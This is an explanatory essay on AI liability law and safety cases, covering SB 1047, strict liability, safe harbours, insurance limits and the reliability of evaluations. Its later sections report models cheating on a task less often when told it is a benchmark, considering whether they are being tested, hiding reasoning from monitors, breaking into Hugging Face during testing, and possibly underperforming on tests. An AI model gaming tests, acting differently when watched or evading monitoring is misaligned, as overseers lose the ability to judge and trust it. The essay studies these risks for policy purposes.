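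The last major change came in August. According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the criminal penalty for perjury and the planned Frontier Model Division. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out that reasonable care was already the default standard in common law and nobody would have to "prove" anything.

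The amendments gradually moved the bill away from safety cases. A document required to provide reasonable assurance must justify confidence in an outcome, as a safety case does. A duty of reasonable care instead concerns the developer's conduct, and whoever sues normally has to prove a breach.

### What weight the protocol would have had

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August and the Senate passed it the next day. The bill required developers to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the state's attorney general the full version on request. They had to keep the full version for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Each year, a senior officer had to sign a statement that assessed, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

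If the attorney general sued, the court would have considered four matters in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of the protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer had followed it;
3. how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
4. the quality and rigour of the developer's work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risks.

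The California Legislature made all of these factors "relevant but not conclusive". A developer that had written an excellent protocol and followed it would have had a good defence, but not immunity. If it had ignored the protocol, the court could have seen from the document which precautions the company knew about and did not take. Faithfully following a poor protocol would have been a weak defence, especially if competitors had better ones.

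The comparison with competitors would have given the industry's best practices some legal force. Once one developer started to monitor its users closely, others would have had to explain why they did not. The comparison would have done little to help the attorney general if every developer had been equally careless. But since none of the four matters was conclusive, the court could still have found that the whole industry had failed to take reasonable care.

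Under earlier versions of the bill, the Frontier Model Division would have drafted model jury instructions based on similar questions, including how rigorous the protocol was and whether following it fully might have avoided the harm. In the March version, these instructions were for suits by injured people. The final bill gave the attorney general the power to sue for damages and, for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training. The limit rose to 30% for later violations. The bill left other laws in place, so victims could still have brought ordinary negligence suits and used the published protocol as evidence.

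Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that the bill would have either created duties of reasonable care or codified existing duties and made them more specific. If the duties already existed, the veto left them intact, but claimants lost the documents and test records that would have helped them prove a breach.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting. He did not criticise the duty of reasonable care in his message, and he wanted "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires published frameworks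 but does not include that duty.

### When careful developers still cause harm

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, thought the April version of the bill applied the wrong test. He argued that nobody knew how to make frontier systems safe, so a developer could adopt every recognised precaution and still cause a disaster. The attorney general would then have to prove that the protocol had not provided reasonable assurance, which would be extremely difficult if nobody had thought of a better precaution at the time.

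Weil preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and pose a serious and foreseeable danger of injury or damage even when everyone is careful. Weil argued that training the largest models fits this description, although he expected some courts to be reluctant to treat software development this way.

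In the earlier example, suppose the developer does the $20 million of security work and the remaining probability of the $50 billion accident is 1 in 2,000. The expected loss is still $25 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer can ignore this loss because it has taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would have to pay if the accident happened, so it has a reason to look for safeguards that nobody has thought of.

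Critics worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil replied that a model expected to do more good than harm should still be profitable to build. This is plausible if the developer can charge for most of the good, but less convincing if it gives the model away, since the benefits then go to users while the developer remains liable for the harm.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, proposed a compromise in June 2024. Developers of the most advanced systems would be strictly liable for harm. If a somewhat less capable system caused harm, a court would presume that its developer had been negligent unless the developer proved otherwise. A safety case would be especially valuable under this presumption, because the developer would have to convince the court that it had been careful. This is similar to affirmative safety, except that the developer has to make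 its argument after the harm instead of before.

Strict liability would make the safety case less important in court, since the claimant would not have to prove a breach. The safety case could still affect punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct.

### Would companies write less?

A company that expects to be sued has a reason not to write down its doubts. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeal court decided in 1981, the jury heard that Ford had known of inexpensive ways to protect the Pinto's fuel tank and had not used them. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A candid safety case could be equally damaging evidence, because it would list the remaining dangers and explain why the company accepted them.

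Claimants already use AI companies' safety records in this way. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing for its model GPT-4o into a week, and that its moderation system had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

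Developers could respond by leaving numerical estimates out of their safety cases, or by having lawyers commission the risk assessments to try to keep them confidential. Either would make the safety case less useful for its original purpose. For example, engineers could not fix weaknesses that were reported only to the legal department.

One reply is that failing to test or keep records also carries legal risk. A missing test may suggest carelessness, and a company with no record of its reasoning will struggle to show that it was careful. SB 1047 would have added to this pressure by requiring developers to keep records of their tests, though such a rule cannot easily make anyone write down a private worry.

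Kolt and colleagues suggested legal protection for reports. Extending it to safety cases would let companies be more candid, but claimants would lose the best record of what the developer knew. Strict liability avoids part of this conflict. The company has to pay whether or not its documents reveal carelessness, so it has less to gain by hiding them.

Some companies have been candid even without such protection. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the gap in its chemical and biological filters in its August 2026 risk report. If someone had used a model to make a weapon while the gap existed, the victims' lawyers could have quoted the report. This is encouraging, but it is only one company's disclosure, and no one had sued Anthropic over the gap when it published the report.

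### Safe harbours and the polished safety case

A safety case might instead protect the company too well. Jurors cannot easily judge a technical argument of several hundred pages, and may take its length as a sign of care. The Nimrod's safety case was expensive and still missed a fatal danger. A risk case written before release would help by showing the court which objections the developer had heard and how it had answered them.

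Government approval could make a safety case an even stronger defense against liability. The Center for AI Policy's model bill of April 2024 combined permits with liability. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists "civil and criminal liability measures for non-compliance or misuse of AI systems" among the bill's main provisions, and the group also described the bill as including "civil liability reform".

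This bill would have required a developer to explain, before training, why its model's intended capabilities were safe. After an accident, that explanation would be an obvious document to examine. The developer could reply that federal officials had read it and granted a permit. American courts generally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. This seems a sensible rule for AI permits too, since an official may have approved the application based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

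A safe harbour goes further by protecting a company from some lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from certain civil suits if they published their models' design specifications (PYMNTS, 2025). Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain legally responsible when they used AI in their work. According to VentureBeat, developers would have 30 days to update their disclosures after changing a model, and records of training data and test results would become the evidence that a company had met its duty of care.

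The RISE Act would reward openness, but a developer could accurately describe a poorly protected model and still qualify for the safe harbour. A safe harbour could instead require an adequate safety case, but expert reviewers would again be needed to judge whether the case was adequate. If they did so before release, the process would resemble a voluntary licence that gives the developer protection from lawsuits.

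The Rhode Island Legislature's *H 5224* (2025) would have imposed strict liability, but allowed a developer to defend itself by showing that its model had met the standard of care that applies to a human doing the same job. This test is workable for an AI system that gives medical advice, but much less helpful for a model that helps a terrorist, because there is no recognised standard of care for that task.

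### Losses larger than the company

Even a claimant with a well-proven case cannot recover more money than the defendant and its insurers have, which weakens the defendant's incentive to take care. If the company in the earlier example has assets of $10 billion, it cannot pay for a $50 billion accident. Reducing the accident's probability by 1 in 1,000 then saves the company only about $10 million in expected damages, so it has a financial reason to skip the $20 million precaution, even though skipping it is negligent.

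The first of Weil's two proposed remedies was compulsory liability insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. If the company had to insure itself for $25 billion and the premium accurately reflected the risk, the security work would reduce the premium by about $25 million, which is more than the work costs. An insurer would also have a reason to read the safety case critically before covering a model, and a reckless developer might not find affordable cover.

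Weil also wanted courts to award large punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A company might, for example, pay for the risk of a $50 billion disaster after an incident that caused $5 million of damage. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, the punitive award in this example would be $45 million, a serious penalty but very small compared with the possible disaster.

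In a blog post about a new paper, the Institute for Law & AI argued that insurers were unlikely to model many of the most significant AI risks accurately, or to persuade the companies they insured to take meaningful precautions. It cited cybersecurity insurance as a discouraging precedent. Insurers price car insurance using records of many accidents, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A safety case might help an insurer understand one model, but if the insurer accepts the developer's estimate of the risk, any mistake in it will affect the premium.

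These difficulties limit what liability can achieve for the worst outcomes. No court can award damages after human extinction, and a government might itself have to rescue the victims of a smaller catastrophe. Liability is better suited to serious accidents that a large company and its insurers can afford to pay for. Bengio and colleagues wanted to combine it with safety cases and evaluations that have real consequences.

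### Liability proposals after the veto

Several later proposals would make it easier to sue AI companies. Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill defines "express warranty", a concept close to the false assurances that concerned Bengio and colleagues. If a developer had promised customers a particular safeguard, plaintiffs could use the promise against it. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, individuals and both federal and state attorneys general could sue in federal court, and contracts could not waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit a company's liability.

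States also expanded liability for AI. In December 2025, Ryan, Vance and Boley warned insurance professionals in *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks* that many new state laws gave people new rights to sue. These laws covered subjects such as professional licensing and whistleblowing, as well as frontier models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026) is a model state bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, and could bring class actions. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. The bill would leave negligence claims in place, according to the institute's summary, so a safety case could still matter in a suit that claimed both strict liability and negligence.

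The state laws on frontier AI include a narrower form of liability for false claims. California's SB 53 penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer does not break the law merely because events later prove it wrong. The version of New York's RAISE Act described in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* banned false statements in safety documents but gave victims no right to sue. By December 2026, no American court was publicly known to have decided whether a frontier developer's safety case showed reasonable care.

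## Whether to require safety cases before evaluation methods are reliable

A board, regulator or court that reads a safety case has to judge its evidence. In 2023 and 2024, much of that evidence would have come from capability evaluations, which were still immature. Some authors saw this as a reason for governments to delay requiring safety cases, while others saw it as a reason for developers to delay building or releasing more powerful models.

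### What the tests of 2024 could establish

Both sides agreed that the tests were limited. Bengio and colleagues wrote that evaluations could sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". Testers spot-checked models in particular settings, and a model that showed no dangerous capability there might show one in a slightly different setting, or after someone had improved it.

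Because tests can miss much of a model's ability, a decision that depends on the model staying below a red line needs a large safety margin. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous once it can solve 50% of a set of laboratory problems. If the testers may have missed 30 percentage points of its ability, the developer should stop at a measured score of 20%. This margin will hold back some harmless models, but better tests would let developers shrink it.

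Anderljung and colleagues had given a similar account in 2023. People testing for a dangerous capability mostly chose an undesirable behaviour and improvised ways to draw it out of the model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests that were safe to run, worked the same way on every model, depended less on the tester's judgement and gave a strong indication of real danger.

AISI said in August 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, because anyone who tried would have to assume the results of future experiments or rely on methods that did not exist yet. It expected practice on weaker models to help, though many of the details would be different for more advanced ones. AISI also noted that a red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence of safety only if the red team was skilled and had good reason to try hard, so a safety case that cites such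 a result also needs to argue that both were true.

### The argument for waiting

Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature government action could cause ossification, in which the law keeps developers following today's practices after better ones appear. Early rules could also burden research on making AI reliable and safe, and so worsen the problem they were meant to solve. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest first in standards and tests, recruit experts, and regularly update any requirements with technical advice.

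Safety cases are less likely than detailed rules to lock in outdated methods, but this could still happen informally. Once a regulator has accepted one form of argument, other companies have a good reason to copy it, even if the tests behind it have become too easy. The shortage of experts is a stronger objection, because reviewing safety cases depends so much on judgement.

Buhl and colleagues supported safety cases but suggested that regulators might want to delay using them until they could explain more clearly what they expected from developers. They also wrote that using safety cases might be inadvisable if the problems of method and review went unsolved, because the conclusions could be unreliable or biased and people could trust them too much.

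However, they did not want developers to wait for mature methods before writing safety cases. Researchers need practice to work out good methods, so waiting would slow that work.

### The argument against waiting

Miotti and Wasil, and later Wasil and colleagues, drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. Under affirmative safety, poor tests are a reason for the company to stop, because without good tests it cannot show that its plans are safe.

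Miotti and Wasil compared their proposal with nuclear regulation, which requires an operator to show that a reactor keeps the added risk of cancer below a fixed limit. A similar requirement would have been much harder for AI developers to meet, because they lacked the established methods that nuclear engineers have for estimating such a risk.

Waiting is also risky because legislation takes time. In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil noted that many experts thought extreme dangers could plausibly emerge within two to five years. If a government waits for reliable tests before it starts writing a law, dangerous models may arrive before the law is in force. Bengio and colleagues thought that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

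The disagreement matters most when a test is inconclusive. Under the release protocol of Anderljung and colleagues, the developer could release a model with some precautions if the assessors found no severe risk but were still notably uncertain. The developer would restrict transfers of the weights to high-risk parties and watch carefully for signs of danger. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could be reclassified as posing no severe risk. Their example of such a model was an assistant that could read and summarise scientific papers as well as a person but had no new insights.

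Under affirmative safety, the same inconclusive assessment would block the release. An advantage of the protocol from Anderljung and colleagues is that it produces evidence from real use. A year of monitoring could reveal a lot about common kinds of misuse, such as fraud. It would reveal much less about a catastrophe that a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing each year, because the year would probably pass without one whether or not the risk was acceptable.

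Both approaches lead to the same response to the worst assessment results. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a developer to withhold its model and consider deleting it if assessors found a severe risk that the developer could not reduce with enough confidence.

### Missing safeguards and unreliable reviews

Buhl and colleagues partly agreed with both sides because they distinguished between two problems. One is that there may be no known way to make a very capable model safe. The other is that people may not know how to write and review a safety case well enough to tell whether a model is safe.

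Suppose a model can design a new pathogen, and users can get round every known safeguard within an hour. An honest developer cannot write an adequate safety case for general release, and the model should not be released. The government can require a safety case before better safeguards exist, because the requirement already leads to the right decision. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, better safeguards are a prerequisite for deploying such a model, not for using safety cases to make decisions.

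Suppose a developer has a new safeguard that may well work, and submits a long safety case arguing that it does. The reviewers have no agreed standard of evidence, and two competent teams reach opposite verdicts. Approval by either team would then be weak evidence about the model, which gives decision-makers a reason not to rely on the safety case.

A weak review may give good grounds for stopping a model, even if it gives poor grounds for clearing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that reviewers approve 95% of the safety cases for safe models and 60% of those for dangerous ones.

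| | Safe models | Dangerous models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |
| Rejected | 45 | 40 | 47% |

The chance that a model is dangerous falls only from 10% to 6.6% after an approval, but rises to 47% after a rejection. A board could therefore sensibly stop after a rejection and still want other evidence after an approval. This would delay 45 safe models. It works only if the reviewers have some skill, since a random rejection would not be evidence of danger.

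It is less clear what should happen to a model when nobody can rely on its safety case. Confidence that a very capable model is safe requires both a safeguard and a way to tell that it works. An unreliable review is therefore also a reason to wait, unless there is other good evidence of safety. Waiting is unnecessary for a weak model, because it probably could not do serious harm even without safeguards.

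Much of the dispute over timing therefore depends on whether a particular model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, which developers determine with capability evaluations. If the evaluations miss a dangerous capability, the model will get the lenient treatment meant for weak models.

### What 300,000 trials without a failure would show

Even a very large test can support only a limited claim. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials to make this chance no more than 5%:

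(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

To support a claim that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total.

Showing that a model can do something takes far less work than showing that it can't. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 per attempt (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If the model had failed all 12 times, AISI could have been 95% confident only that its success rate was below about 22%. At the same cost per attempt, 300,000 attempts would cost about $50 million.

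A developer that could run so many trials would still have trouble applying the result to a catastrophe. The trials may not be independent. If testers write 300 dangerous requests and a program rewords each one 1,000 times, the model may treat all the versions of a request alike. In the worst case, the 300,000 trials are equivalent to 300, which support a failure-rate limit of only about 1 in 100.

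The test also has to resemble real use, which is difficult when some users search for requests that make the model fail. Even a correctly estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may not be reassuring for a popular service, because 100 million requests a day would produce 1,000 daily failures.

Most of those failures would not cause a catastrophe. Testers cannot stage a real catastrophe, so they have to count something milder, such as dangerous instructions that the model should have refused to give. To work out the probability of a catastrophe, they also have to estimate how often someone would follow the instructions, succeed and get past other defences, and the trials provide no evidence about those later steps.

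More trials don't help if the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it identifies a task as a test but does something dangerous in 1 of every 100 real tasks. If it identifies all 300,000 trials as tests, it will pass every one, and its failure rate in use will be 1,000 times the limit the trials seemed to establish.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

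Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that advanced AI systems might behave differently under evaluation, so tests that looked only at behaviour might fail. By late 2026, testers had evidence that some models often considered whether they were being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described what the institute had learned from testing models before release. In 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

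A model that considers this possibility may dismiss it or behave the same way regardless, so the test did not necessarily give a misleading result in 96% of runs. But a developer who relies on such a test has to explain why the model's suspicion made no difference.

Anthropic's own audit looked for cases in which a model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. An investigator used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness had shaped such a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached this score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's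 behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reviewer does not know how far to discount the test results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

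A developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with the added line would have underestimated the cheating rate by a factor of about five. The experiment covered one artificial task, chosen because it seemed the most revealing, and peralice called the results very tentative. The underestimate is still a useful example of what a safety case would have to rule out.

Test awareness makes the 300,000 trials much less useful. Suppose that in 96% of them the model considered whether it was being tested, and a cautious reviewer ignored those trials. The remaining 12,000 would support a limit of only 1 in 4,000, and only if the model had no unspoken suspicions in them. The reviewer might be too cautious, but nobody can tell without knowing how the model behaves when it is sure it isn't being tested.

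This evidence supports one side's warning that decision-makers should not rely on early safety cases, and the other side's view that a clean test does not justify a release. But it weakens the assumption that governments can wait for reliable tests, because more capable models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Testing in 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that the pace of development and rapidly rising computing costs were also putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Some had far less time to study a model before its release, just as capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

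Safety testing had also become more dangerous. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing and without human direction. AISI has also acknowledged an incident during its own testing. Requiring more tests before release could therefore add some risk unless testers also improve test security.

Safety cases could instead rely less on tests and more on monitoring, which means watching what a model does and reading its written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) called the ability to monitor models "a core pillar of our safety cases". But they found signs that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. Better-trained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down,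 and some training methods can make models better at controlling what they write.

Governments that waited after 2024 did not get a settled method for reviewing safety cases. Researchers may have gained better evaluation tools over the next two years, but frontier models also became harder to evaluate. A government that still prefers to wait needs some reason to expect the tools to improve faster than the difficulty grows.

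### The decline of the inability argument

In 2024, developers could avoid some of these problems by arguing that their models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues did not expect these inability arguments to remain the main kind, and noted that the stakes would be higher by the time developers had to rely on other arguments.

That time has come for cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations and spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security than the earlier network and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in.

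According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

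The result does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, because the test made the attack easier in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

However, an inability argument has to hold even with the safeguards off. The lack of defenders and the head start leave some room to argue that a well-guarded network would survive, but OpenAI is not making that argument. It rates both models' cyber capability as "Critical", and AISI says its results support this rating.

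A safety case for these models would therefore have to rely on another kind of argument, such as one about safeguards and monitoring. That argument might hold while the model stays on OpenAI's computers, but it would fail if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards.

Inability arguments may also be weakening in other fields. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered chemistry and biology as well as hacking, drew on research on more than 30 frontier systems and found AI becoming competitive with human experts. Inability arguments can still be used, because a model that is dangerous in one way may be too weak to be dangerous in another. When METR agreed in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophic misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, it relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

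The best reason in 2024 to delay requiring safety cases was that most models did not yet need a sophisticated one. The models that are most capable at hacking now need one.

### Is a high-confidence safety case possible?

AISI did not expect even its 2024 safety case sketches to inspire high confidence, partly because researchers disagreed about which method might eventually work. Advocates of formal proofs considered them necessary for adequate safety, but most frontier developers were not using them, and AISI thought it unclear whether they could work for frontier models. Other researchers hoped that AI systems could help people supervise models more capable than themselves. AISI was unsure about that too, because experiments on current models could only approximate the problem.

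Bengio and colleagues thought some of the research might need breakthroughs, and did not know whether it could succeed in time. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If making AI safe remained too difficult, they expected that governments would need extreme measures to stop companies from cutting corners.

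As a more modest option, Buhl and colleagues suggested that a developer that could not justify a general release might be able to justify a particular application, such as letting a few vetted security firms use a hacking model. Reviewers could examine most of the ways this could go wrong. The developer would lose customers and the public would lose some legitimate uses, but the developer would have a commercial reason to find better evidence and widen access.

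### Duties that begin at a capability milestone

Bengio and colleagues also proposed a way for governments to legislate before they know how fast AI will improve. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. This would avoid much of the delay of passing a law after a danger appears, without imposing the strict requirements on models plainly too weak to cause a catastrophe.

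The approach fits well with the distinction Buhl and colleagues made. Developers could write safety cases for practice below the first milestone. Above it, a missing or clearly inadequate safety case would be enough to stop a release, even while reviewers were improving their methods.

Like Anthropic's promise of an affirmative case, the duty will not begin if an evaluation misses the capability that should trigger it. A developer may also have a reason not to look hard for that capability. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require companies to give outside auditors extensive access from the start of a model's development, including the ability to train the model further. Anderljung and colleagues suggested testing models partway through training, which could give a developer time to prepare its safety case before the model was ready for release.

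Capabilities can also rise too abruptly for a safety margin on a single test to work. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. If a law had set the milestone at a 20% success rate on that network, regulators could not have predicted from the older model's results that the next one would pass it so easily. The easier network that Mythos Preview defeated in April was a better early signal. A law could impose its first duties when a model passes a test of that kind, though it would then cover some models still far from causing a catastrophe.

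Computing power is a cruder trigger, but a government can set it before training begins, and a model cannot avoid it by underperforming on a test. It may still miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently and catch a harmless one that took a lot of computing power to train. Using both triggers would catch some models that one alone would miss. The state laws passed in America so far rely on measures of size, such as a developer's revenue, so they can impose the same duties on a company regardless of how its model performs on Zero Energy.
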